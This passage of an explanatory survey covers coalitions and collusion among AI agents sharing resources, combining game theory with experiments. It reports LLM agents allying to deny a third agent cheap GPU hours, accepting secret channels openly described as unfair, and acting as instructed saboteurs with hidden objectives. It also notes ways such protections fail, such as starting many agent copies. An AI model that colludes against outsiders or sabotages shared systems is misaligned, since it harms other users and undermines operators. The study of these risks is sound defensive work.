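Both models sent about the same number of requests to A overall whether the agents in a group shared a number or had different ones, but sharing affected whether the group split up. Sol chose B only when its number was high, so a shared high number sent most of a group to B at once. Haiku's choices did not depend on the numbers, and Luna's barely did, so private numbers do not solve the problem for every model.

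Feedback can also make a whole group switch servers at once. In a version where neither server ever failed, all 16 Luna agents first chose A, which served six of them. The other ten saw that B had been idle and all went there. B served two, and the remaining eight all went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups.

The cost of moving together grows quickly with the number of agents. Suppose $n$ agents each choose a resource with probability $p$. The variance of its load, a measure of how widely the load swings, is

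$$n\,p(1-p) \text{ if they choose independently, and } n^2 p(1-p) \text{ if one draw decides for all.}$$

When 50 agents choose between two equally likely roads, the number on each road typically differs from 25 by about 3.5 if they choose independently, and by 25 if they all make the same choice.

When 47 of 50 agents crowd onto one road, each of the 47 would gain by switching to another. A coalition deviates because its members gain, so this crowding doesn't fit the pattern, though an operator who sees it might suspect a coalition. Profitable joint moves in the games described earlier also usually require members to do different things, as when two agents trade places or one leaves a queue so that its partner waits less. Agents that all respond in the same way are bad at this. A shared model may help agents predict one another, but in these experiments it did not help them divide up the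 resources.

The two problems also call for different remedies. Private random numbers, or messages that differ between agents, can break up an accidental crowd. In groups of 20 GPT-5.4-mini agents, for example, the average trip took 65 minutes when only five agents received the warning and the rest received yesterday's travel times, compared with 71 minutes when nobody received the warning and 95 when everybody did. A coalition that wants to take turns or toss coins needs a signal that its members share and can use to assign different roles. An operator can therefore give agents private random numbers without giving a coalition that shared signal.

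### Overload and "tribes"

Two further studies use group terms for behavior that involves no agreement. In Mori and Johnson's *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), three or four agents each decide in every round whether to request one unit of a resource that can serve only one or two of them. An agent scores 1 if it requests a unit and total demand is within capacity, or if it holds back and demand exceeds capacity. Otherwise it loses 1.

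With four agents and a capacity of two, larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku in 53.8%. Four agents that each tossed a fair coin would overload it in 31.25%. Mori and Johnson conclude that more capable agents can be worse for the system, but acknowledge that the runs also differed in the personalities assigned to the agents and in how the researchers added randomness. With three agents and a capacity of one, the overload rate was 25% when all the agents were told to be cautious and 89% when all were told to be optimistic.

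Agents in this game can overload the system and still be in equilibrium. Suppose three of the four agents make requests. Each of the three loses 1, and any one of them would also lose 1 by holding back, because the system would then cope and the scoring rule penalizes agents that hold back when it copes. The fourth agent scores 1 and has no reason to move. Three requests are therefore a Nash equilibrium, as are two. Each option becomes less attractive as more agents choose it, so the theorem for single choices applies and both equilibria are strong. The system could be overloaded in every round while no coalition had any reason to change its behavior. The scoring rule causes this, and an operator could remove the problem by dropping that penalty, since any one of the three would then gain by holding back.

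The "tribes" in this study are statistical clusters. The researchers pooled 154 agents from 43 runs and sorted them by habits such as how often they made requests. They labelled 48% opportunistic, 27% aggressive and 25% conservative. The agents did not communicate or know who the others were, and members of the same "tribe" mostly never met, so the clusters don't show whether agents formed coalitions.

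*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) builds tribes into the game. Seven agents, built on very small models such as GPT-2, competed for a resource with a capacity between one and six. Each model predicted the next round's demand from recent figures, and a program then turned the prediction into a probability of making a request. In the most elaborate version, a rule let agents join others with similar tendencies and leave groups that performed badly. Because the experimenter programmed that rule, the study cannot show whether language models would form tribes unprompted.

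When capacity was below about half the number of agents, overload was lowest with agents that made requests at random, at a rate matched to capacity. Above that point, populations with varied models and learning did best. Tribes reduced overload when the resource was scarce because the seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and one loner, which prevented them from all moving together.

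Johnson also reports that when capacity was one, some tribe members won 84% of rounds while the system was overloaded in 91.5% of them. An agent can win an overloaded round only by not requesting the resource. Most of those wins must therefore have come from rounds in which the agent made no request, so they are not evidence that a tribe captured the resource.

### An ally for the cheap hours

An experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from *RSI Arena*'s, comes much closer to a real coalition. Agents A, B and C queue in that order for one GPU. Each has a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. The first 20 hours cost $30 each, and later hours cost $150 each. Each agent starts with $180, just enough to pay for the first stage at the lower price, and receives $500 when it finishes that stage.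 An agent that has just finished a stage may move one other agent to the front of the queue, and then goes to the back.

If nobody uses this power, all three agents complete their first stage in 18 hours. Only two cheap hours remain, and nobody can afford the $600 that a second stage costs at the higher price, so no job is finished. But if A and C keep moving each other ahead of B, they can run their four stages in exactly the 20 cheap hours and both finish. B never gets a cheap hour, and it cannot afford the $900 its first stage would cost at the higher price. The alliance is a joint deviation that benefits both members and harms an outsider, so it is collusion in both the game theorist's and the economist's sense.

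In four of six trials, A used its power after its first stage, and it never chose B. This means little by itself, because B was already next in line and moving it forward would have changed nothing. In several logs, A wrote of "creating an ally" and of sharing the remaining cheap hours with C. In others, it expected no benefit and wanted to unsettle its competitors. C moved A ahead in four of the six trials and B in the other two. Six trials are enough to show that agents can find such an alliance, but not to estimate how often they would.

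The alliance depends on A moving C ahead of B one more time after A has finished both of its own stages, when A gains nothing by doing so. The pair tended to complete the plan when this move was free. When each move cost $80, A finished its job and did not pay again, so C completed only its first stage.

The fee is a weak safeguard. Huang and colleagues count it as a safeguard because it made the alliance temporary, but a deal can harm an outsider before a member abandons it. A coalition-proof equilibrium need not withstand the deal with the fee, because A has no reason to keep the deal and C should refuse it. But C accepted, and by the time A abandoned the deal, only four cheap hours remained, too few for B's first stage.

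The experiment also gave the agents a command whose only purpose was to favour one competitor over another. Most shared clusters have no such command, but an operator who lets agents swap places or lend each other priority would create something similar.

### Agreeing to collude and profiting from it

Agents readily accept tools for colluding when offered them. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered players in two competitive games a private channel or secret advice to share with one partner. Ten of twelve models accepted both at least 98% of the time, even though the offer described the tools as unfair to the other players. The other two always refused that offer but often accepted when it was worded neutrally. The partner also had to agree, so in some cases far fewer alliances formed than offers were accepted. GPT-4.1 always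 accepted the private channel, but only 30% of its offers led to an active alliance.

Accepting a channel is different from gaining by it. Nakamura and colleagues, whose definition of collusion as damage to the designer's objective appeared earlier, also measured whether the coalition came out ahead. An agent's regret is how much more it could have scored by changing its own choice while everyone else kept theirs. If $r_i(x)$ is agent $i$'s score at outcome $x$, its regret is

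$$\delta_i(x) = \max_{x_i'} r_i(x_i', x_{-i}) - r_i(x).$$

The coalition's advantage is the outsiders' average regret minus its members' average regret. If the members could each have scored 1 more and the outsiders 3 more, the advantage is 2. When nobody has any regret, the outcome is a Nash equilibrium with respect to these scores. Regret covers only individual changes, so the advantage does not measure how much the coalition gained by deviating together. It could be positive only because the outsiders chose badly.

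In the main test, agents divided software tasks among themselves. Each claimed at most one task, and the team lost points if two agents claimed the same one. The researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without suggesting that they collude, and compared the results with runs that had only a public channel. They tested 19 models on ten matched problems each.

With a private channel, the coalition's advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models, but chance alone would produce a rise for about half of them. The average rise was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel had no clear effect on what the agents did. Its effect on their conversations was clearer. Another language model rated the conversations for signs of collusion from 0 to 5, and the average rating rose by 0.51, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71. In a follow-up with 50 problems, GPT-4.1-mini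 gained a significant advantage, but the researchers had picked it because its first result was high.

When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own combined score, the advantage rose for 15 of the 19 models, and the collusion rating also rose by at least one point for 15. Even then, agents sometimes planned to collude without doing so, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Pairs of agents built on Kimi K2, for example, discussed collusion but did not take the better choices available to them, so they gained little even when they could choose their tasks first.

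Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, found the same gap in a version of this task, where coalitions gained no measurable advantage with any model the researchers tested. In a coding task, however, a pair of agents assigned to collude succeeded in 30% of runs. Planning to collude is therefore a poor predictor of damage, and the amount of damage depends on the task.

These results probably apply more to agents given a private channel than to agents in general. The channel in the software task also let its users exchange more messages, so Nakamura and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the extra communication from the effect of secrecy. The tasks were short and had exact scores, so they gave agents little chance to build trust or repay favours.

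### Objectives outside the payoff table

A coalition can do harm even when it doesn't profit. In a hospital simulation, Nakamura and colleagues told some agents to reduce the whole system's score even at their own expense. When the coalition included the agent that controlled shared supplies, the loss relative to the best possible result was between 16% and 30% of the possible range, compared with 4% to 9% for ordinary agents. The saboteurs also lowered their own scores. A strong equilibrium does not protect against such sabotage, because it assumes that agents refuse any deviation that lowers their payoffs in the table.

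To describe partly compromised agents, the researchers use a weighted average of the intended objective and a hidden one, with weight $\lambda$ on the hidden part. The earlier example of three GPU pools, where three agents settled in pool A, two in B and one in C, shows how little weight may be enough. If an agent in A moves to C, its own wait rises from 6 hours to 8, and so does the wait of the agent already there, from 4 hours to 8. By the payoff table, this is a mistake. But suppose the mover puts weight $1-\lambda$ on shortening its own wait and weight $\lambda$ on lengthening the other agent's. It will then move if

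$$4\lambda > 2(1-\lambda), \quad\text{which means}\quad \lambda > \tfrac13.$$

One such agent can upset an allocation that no coalition of ordinary agents would leave.

Hidden objectives can also leave a game without a pure-strategy equilibrium. Suppose two agents choose between two identical pools. Agent 1 wants a pool to itself, and agent 2 secretly wants to slow agent 1 down. Agent 2 moves whenever they are apart, and agent 1 moves whenever they are together, so no pair of definite choices is stable. The existence results for agents with different preferences do not cover this case, because they assume that agents care how many others share their resource, not who they are.

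An operator cannot tell from the damage to the designer's objective which of these problems it has. Measured against an even split, the 50 agents stuck on one road would count as collusive to a degree of about 35 minutes per trip, although they had no plan or hidden aim. One useful check is whether the agents are worse off because of their own behavior and stop when they receive different information, as accidental crowds sometimes do. An agent with a hidden aim may accept the loss and continue.

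The saboteurs in the hospital experiment got their aims from the researchers' instructions, so the results show what agents with such aims can do but not how often models develop them. However, someone who deploys an agent on a shared cluster can write similar instructions, and the cluster's operator may never see them.

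## Designing joint policies when no strong equilibrium exists

When agents can randomize their choices or pay one another, there may be no joint policy that withstands every coalition. The operator can then give the agents a common objective, act on their behalf, reward them for exposing one another, or choose the policy that gives coalitions the least to gain by deviating. Each method works only if the operator knows something about the agents, such as what they want or whether they can keep a deal. Some of these methods would also help sellers run a cartel.

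### A common objective

If every agent tries to maximise the welfare of the whole system, the outcome with the highest welfare is a k-strong equilibrium for every $k$, because a coalition could gain only by raising welfare above its maximum. *Collaborative Coalitions in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2023) uses this fact to show that k-strong equilibria always exist in such systems.

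In the earlier example of three GPU pools, the stable allocation also has the lowest possible total waiting time, 34 hours. The two agents in pool B could each gain on average by tossing a coin to decide which of them moves to pool C. But the move would raise the total waiting time, so agents that care only about the total would refuse.

Some k-strong equilibria are much worse than the best outcome. Suppose tasks X and Y are each worth 1 if at least one agent does them. Agent 1 can do either task, while agent 2 can do only X or stay idle. If agent 1 does X and agent 2 stays idle, welfare is 1 and neither agent can raise it alone. Together they can raise it to 2 if agent 1 switches to Y and agent 2 does X.

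Ferguson and colleagues divide the welfare of the worst k-strong equilibrium by the highest possible welfare, a ratio known as the k-strong price of anarchy. In problems like this one, where a task counts once however many agents do it, the worst case is 1/2 if agents act alone and 1 if all of them can act together. A longer paper by the same team, *Collaborative Decision-Making and the k-Strong Price of Anarchy in Common Interest Games* (2023), gives a method for the cases in between. Imagine that a random group of $k$ out of $n$ agents switches from the equilibrium to its part of the best outcome. No such switch can raise welfare. If both outcomes cover a task, the switch can leave it undone only if the group includes the agent now doing it and omits the agent that does it in the best outcome. The probability of this is at most $\frac{k(n-k)}{n(n-1)}$. Counting the remaining tasks in the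 same way shows that the ratio is at least

$$\frac{n-1}{2n-1-k}.$$

With 20 agents, this bound is 50% for agents acting alone, 56% for groups of up to five, 66% for groups of up to ten and 79% for groups of up to 15. The exact worst case, which Ferguson and colleagues compute with a linear program, may be better. When agents share the operator's objective, coalitions help the operator, so it should let the agents coordinate in groups as large as its resources allow.

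Larger groups take longer to reach an equilibrium. If each agent has $m$ actions and groups take turns improving welfare, raising the group size $k$ by one multiplies the worst-case bound on the number of comparisons by $m/(m-1)$, or 1.5 with three pools. Even for single agents, the bound is roughly $3^{20}$, or 3.5 billion, with 20 agents and three pools. However, Ferguson and colleagues cite evidence that these worst cases are fragile, so typical systems may reach an equilibrium much faster.

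The guarantee no longer applies if an agent has a hidden objective. How much this matters depends on how far the best outcome is ahead of its alternatives. Suppose the two agents in pool B secretly put weight $\lambda$ on their own expected waits and $1-\lambda$ on the total. The coin toss saves each of them 0.5 hours and adds 3 hours to the total, so they will deviate only if

$$0.5\lambda > 3(1-\lambda), \quad\text{which means}\quad \lambda > \tfrac67.$$

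The earlier game with three agents and two identical queues has no such margin. A coin toss between two agents sharing a queue shortens their expected waits without changing the total, so any hidden weight above zero is enough to make them deviate. An operator can make its policy safer by favouring outcomes that are clearly better than neighbouring ones, but it can give a common objective only to agents it controls.

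### A mediator that acts for the agents

When agents have their own objectives, the operator can offer to act for them. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) call a trusted party that does this a mediator. The mediator announces in advance what it will do for the agents that accept, depending on who accepts. It cannot force anyone to accept, and an agent that refuses chooses its own action. The arrangement is a strong mediated equilibrium if everyone accepts and no coalition can make all its members better off by doing something else.

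Consider the earlier game in which two agents share resource 1 at a cost of 4 each, although they would pay only 3.5 on average if they tossed a coin and the loser moved to resource 2. The loser would pay 5 there, so it would rather stay. A mediator solves the problem with two rules:

- If both agents accept, it tosses the coin and sends one agent to each resource.
- If only one accepts, it sends that agent to resource 1.

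An agent that refuses has a cost of at least 4, since it must either share resource 1 or use resource 2. The two agents have no reason to refuse together either, since they cannot bring their total cost below 7. On a shared cluster, the mediator could be a scheduler that draws lots and submits the jobs itself, so that the loser cannot back out.

A mediator can protect an outcome against coalitions of up to $k$ agents if it can deter each of them from leaving. To do so, it must be able to choose actions for the remaining agents, possibly at random, so that at least one coalition member fails to gain whatever the coalition does. Aumann's condition for strong equilibria in infinitely repeated games relies on the same kind of threat, but a mediator can carry it out in a single round. Protecting an outcome becomes harder as $k$ grows, because larger coalitions leave fewer agents to carry out the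 threat.

The earlier game with four agents and two identical resources shows where the limit can lie. An agent's cost is 1, 4, 5 or 6 when one, two, three or four agents use its resource. The mediator assigns two agents to each resource, so each agent has a cost of 4.

| Agents that leave | What the mediator does with the rest | Lowest average cost for those that leave |
|---|---|---|
| One | Puts two on one resource and one on the other, at random | 4.5 |
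| Two | Puts one on each resource | 4 |
| Three | Puts the last agent on a random resource | About 3.83 |

No single agent or pair can gain by leaving the plan, but a group of three can. If agents can pay one another, no other plan would stop every group of three from leaving. The total cost is always at least 16, so some group of three has a combined cost of at least 12, which it can cut to 11.5 by leaving.

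A mediator sometimes cannot stop even two agents from leaving together. In the game with three agents and two queues, every policy has a total wait of at least 5, so some pair must wait at least 3⅓ in total. If that pair leaves and joins different queues, its total wait is 3 wherever the mediator sends the third agent. Both members can therefore gain if they can pay each other.

Current language models can use mediators. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, describes an experiment in which six models played social dilemmas, scored from 0 if everyone defected to 1 if everyone cooperated. The average score was 0.07 without help, 0.70 with mediators that the agents proposed and voted on, and 0.80 with contracts that made agents compensate one another depending on their actions. When models with higher payoffs became more common over time, the scores with mediators and contracts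 rose to almost 1. The theory behind the experiment covers only agents that deviate alone, so these scores do not show whether mediators would withstand coalitions.

Tewolde also warns that such mechanisms might help agents collude against third parties. Suppose the two producers in the earlier Cournot example, whose cartel would normally collapse, can let the same pricing service set their output. The service sells 3 units for each firm if both delegate, and 4 units for a firm that delegates alone. A firm that refuses can then earn at most 16, less than the 18 it would get in the cartel, so the cartel is stable even if the firms interact only once. A regulator would therefore have reason to worry about a mediator that serves competing sellers, even if the sellers never communicate.

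### Agents with unknown aims

A mediator's threats work only on agents that care about their payoffs and would not deter the saboteurs described in the previous section. In 2006 the computer scientists Ittai Abraham, Danny Dolev, Rica Gonen and Joseph Halpern combined protection against colluders with protection against agents whose aims are unknown. A joint policy is $(k,t)$-robust if no group of up to $k$ agents can gain by deviating together, and no group of up to $t$ other agents can make anyone else worse off. Both conditions must hold even when the two groups act at the same time.

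These two kinds of protection can conflict. In the earlier example with three agents and two queues, without payments or coin tosses, putting two agents in one queue and one in the other is a strong equilibrium. But a saboteur can join the lone agent and double its wait from 1 to 2.

Suppose instead that each agent picks a queue at random. Whatever the other two do, each has an even chance of being in the same queue, so an agent's expected wait is

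$$1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 2.$$

Even two saboteurs working together cannot raise another agent's expected wait. But the average wait is longer, 2 instead of 1⅔, and there is less protection against colluders, because two agents that agree to use different queues can each cut their expected wait to 1.5. An operator may therefore have to decide whether it is more worried about selfish coalitions or sabotage.

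Abraham and colleagues also studied whether agents can do without a trusted party. Some mediators only send messages, such as the result of a private draw for each agent. According to Geffner and Tennenholtz's *Making a Nash Equilibrium Resilient to Coalitions* (2024), agents can replace such a mediator with messages among themselves and withstand coalitions of up to $k$ agents if there are more than $2k$ agents in total and they have a suitable way to punish deviators. A 2019 result requires more than $3k$ agents if messages can take unpredictable amounts of time. Ten agents could therefore withstand coalitions of up to four in the first case and three in the second.

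Protection against arbitrary behavior has a similar threshold. A group of more than $3t$ agents can jointly compute any function, such as a secret draw, even if up to $t$ of them behave arbitrarily, as long as messages arrive on schedule. These thresholds are based on the number of agents, not owners, so a customer who can start enough copies of its agent can defeat all of these protections.

### Rewards for exposing a coalition

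Geffner and Tennenholtz instead give coalition members a reason to betray one another. In their example, three pirates share 300 coins. If exactly two pirates defect, those two get 150 coins each and the third gets nothing. Otherwise, each pirate gets 100. Cooperation by all three is a Nash equilibrium, but any two can gain by defecting together.

An extended version of the game adds an action called Betray. If one of the two rebels betrays while the other defects, the traitor takes all 300 coins. If both betray, the third pirate takes everything. A rebel who expects the other to defect will therefore betray, so the plan to defect together is unstable.

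A Nash equilibrium is semi-strong if no group can deviate together so that every member gains and no single member could then gain more by changing its action again. This condition is weaker than strong equilibrium and stronger than coalition-proof equilibrium. Geffner and Tennenholtz prove that a designer can make any Nash equilibrium semi-strong by adding actions with suitable payoffs, as long as the payoffs in the original game are bounded. If players have no private information, or if their private information is independent, no other Nash equilibrium of the new game is better for any player than the original one.

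If each agent's assigned action is definite, the designer needs to add only one action, reporting:

- If one agent reports and another has deviated, the reporter gets more than the highest payoff in the original game. Every deviator gets less than the lowest.
- If one agent reports and nobody has deviated, the reporter gets less than the lowest payoff.
- If several agents report, they and any other deviators all get less than the lowest payoff.

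Agents that stick to their assigned actions keep their equilibrium payoffs in every case.

In the earlier example of six jobs on three machines, the two largest jobs could gain by trading places with the two smallest. If the game had a reporting action, any of the four could do better by exposing the other three. The reward for reporting would have to be worth more than the lowest cost in the game, which is 3, for a small job alone on a machine.

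Random policies are harder to protect, because an operator cannot tell from one action whether an agent obeyed. Geffner and Tennenholtz let agents bet on one another's actions. Suppose the policy tells an agent to take some action with probability $p$. Another agent can bet on that action, gaining $1-p$ if it is right and losing $p$ if it is wrong. If the first agent really takes the action with probability $q$, the expected profit from the bet is

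$$q(1-p) - (1-q)p = q - p.$$

Betting on an agent that obeys therefore earns nothing on average. When a bet succeeds, its target also pays a large penalty.

In the queue game where each agent picks at random, $p$ is 1/2. If agents 1 and 2 agree that agent 1 always uses the first queue and agent 2 the second, each can earn 1/2 by betting on the other. A penalty above 4, the range of costs in this game times the number of queues, makes the deal no longer worth keeping.

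Two agents could try to hide their deal by tossing a coin to decide who uses which queue. Each would still use both queues equally often, so an outsider could not profit from a simple bet, but a partner that saw the coin could. A more elaborate version of the method handles this kind of private information by letting agents bet on the combined actions of all the others, but the number of actions then grows quickly. With six agents and three pools, each agent has three actions without bets, about 50 with simple bets, and 732 with bets on all the others.

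If everyone follows the policy, nobody reports or bets, so the operator pays no rewards. But agents must believe it would pay, and how much it has to promise is still an open question. Geffner and Tennenholtz suggest that a designer could bluff. That seems risky with software agents, since one might test the promise and share the result.

The method also relies on coalition members being unable to trust one another. If the pirates could commit to defecting, for example by showing each other their code, the option to betray would not matter. Payments between members are also a problem. Two pirates get 200 coins between them by cooperating, but if one pretends to rebel and the other betrays it, the traitor gets 300, which the two can share. An operator whose agents can pay one another should therefore keep rewards well below the penalties. The operator should also choose carefully which equilibrium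 to protect, because the method stabilises wasteful equilibria as readily as good ones.

### Making the incentive to deviate as small as possible

An operator that cannot remove the incentive to deviate can still minimise it. Liu and colleagues look for a joint policy with the lowest coalition exploitability, their measure of how much a coalition can gain per member by deviating. They call such a policy a minimum average-strong equilibrium. One always exists in a finite game, because the largest per-member gain changes continuously with the policy's probabilities and so reaches a minimum.

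In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, coalition exploitability is 0.4 at mutual defection, because the two players could switch to cooperation together and earn 0.6 each instead of 0.2. It is also 0.4 at mutual cooperation, because either player could defect alone and earn 1 instead of 0.6, leaving the other with nothing.

The best policy is to toss a coin to decide which player cooperates while the other defects. Each player then earns 0.5 on average. If one player always defects instead, it earns 1 half the time and 0.2 the other half, an average of 0.6. If both always cooperate, each also earns 0.6. Players gain 0.1 from either deviation, so coalition exploitability is 0.1.

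To see that no policy does better, imagine a game between a correlator, who chooses the joint policy, and a deviator, who chooses a coalition and what it will do. The deviator's payoff is the coalition's average gain, which the correlator tries to keep low. Suppose the deviator has player 1 defect a quarter of the time, player 2 defect a quarter of the time, and both cooperate the other half.

| Outcome the policy chooses | Gain if player 1 defects | Gain if player 2 defects | Average gain if both cooperate | Deviator's expected payoff |
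|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Only player 1 cooperates | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Only player 2 cooperates | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The deviator expects at least 0.1 whatever the policy does, so every policy must leave some coalition a gain of at least 0.1.

The coin toss also raises the players' total payoff from 0.4 at mutual defection to 1. Liu and colleagues define the exploitability welfare frontier as the highest total payoff possible at each level of individual temptation, and prove that allowing more temptation always has diminishing returns. In this game, allowing each player to gain up to 0.1 from defecting adds 0.6 to the total. The operator would have to allow a gain of 0.4 to add the last 0.2 and reach full cooperation.

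The same approach applies to three agents and two queues, where no policy is stable if agents can pay one another. With a fixed split, the two agents that share a queue can gain 0.5 each. If the operator instead draws one of the six possible splits at random, every pair expects to wait 3⅓ in total and could reduce this to 3 by always using different queues, a gain of 1/6 each. No policy can make the largest gain smaller, because every policy leaves some pair with an expected total wait of at least 3⅓.

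However, these figures are averages over the operator's draw. If agents wait for their instructions before making a deal, some draws give them no reason to deviate and others give them a strong reason. In the queue game, a given pair shares a queue in a third of the draws, and its members can then save 0.5 each, as before. An operator that relies on the lower average should keep agents from comparing instructions before they act.

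Agents may still disobey the policy, but the operator can use it to work out how large a deterrent is needed. If each member of a coalition faces a deterrent larger than the coalition exploitability, such as a fine or the effort of coordinating, no coalition can profit on average.

Minimising coalition exploitability can also lead to a better equilibrium. Liu and colleagues tested the Stag Hunt, in which two players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone risks a loss. Standard learning algorithms settled on the worse of the game's two equilibria, while their method found the better one. In larger random games, the policies that standard algorithms learned became more exploitable by pairs as the number of players grew. In random games small enough to solve exactly, requiring that no single player gain by deviating still allowed coalition exploitability close to its minimum.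 The Prisoner's Dilemma is an exception, since that requirement leaves only mutual defection.

### Computing the policy

Liu and colleagues compute the policy by having the correlator and deviator play each other many times. In each round, each chooses what would have worked best against the other's past choices, with some random noise added. After $T$ rounds, the mixture of all the correlator's choices is an approximately optimal policy, with error proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

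Each choice is difficult because there are so many joint actions. Twenty agents choosing among three pools have about 3.5 billion. The method avoids checking them all when each agent affects only a few others. It links two agents in a graph if both affect the payoff of the same agent, which may be one of the two. It then divides the graph into small overlapping groups, solves each group separately and makes the solutions agree where the groups overlap.

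The running time depends on the graph's treewidth, a measure of how far it is from being a tree. Treewidth is 1 for a tree with at least one link, and one less than the number of agents if every pair is linked. Suppose 20 agents are arranged in a line and each affects only itself and its immediate neighbours. The treewidth is 2, so the method works with groups of three agents, each group with 27 combinations of actions. If all 20 can use the same pools, every pair is linked and the treewidth is 19, so the method has no advantage over checking every combination of actions.

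Twenty agents can form more than a million coalitions, but only 210 if no coalition has more than two members. A limit on coalition size may therefore be necessary for the computation, even if it is hard to justify as a description of how agents behave.

Liu and colleagues prove that finding a policy that minimizes the gain from deviating is NP-hard in general, even approximately and even if only single agents can deviate. The task is easier if the operator only needs a policy under which no single agent gains by deviating, because efficient methods can find one in many large games.

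Minimising the gain of the coalition member that gains least would match strong equilibrium more closely, but this is also NP-hard, even when the game has few joint actions and a treewidth of 2. Measuring the average gain makes the problem more tractable. However, it assumes that coalition members can share their gains, so it can overstate the threat from agents that cannot pay one another.

Liu and colleagues also argued that no algorithm could depend on treewidth much less steeply than theirs does, but that argument rests on an assumption that has since been refuted. The assumption is the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that no algorithm for the logic problem SAT is substantially faster than trying every combination of values. In October 2026, AI systems refuted the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis, and therefore the strong version too. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm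 for 3-SAT* (2026) presents one refutation, discovered by an internal Claude model and formalized in the proof-checking language Lean. An OpenAI model also found one, an algorithm whose running time Aaronson (2026) puts at roughly $\exp(n/\sqrt{\log n})$ for $n$ variables.

A much faster way to compute these policies may therefore exist, but the refutations do not provide one. The NP-hardness results still hold because they do not depend on either hypothesis. The new algorithms may not speed up SAT in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is effectively an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

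An operator with interchangeable agents can avoid most of this difficulty. If all the agents have the same costs and options, and coalitions are limited only by size, assigning agents to roles at random never makes a policy more exploitable. The operator then only has to choose how often to use each combination of loads. With twenty agents and three pools, there are 231 such combinations and only 1,770 distinct deviations to check across all coalition sizes. An ordinary computer can solve a linear program of that size quickly, even though the game has a treewidth of 19.
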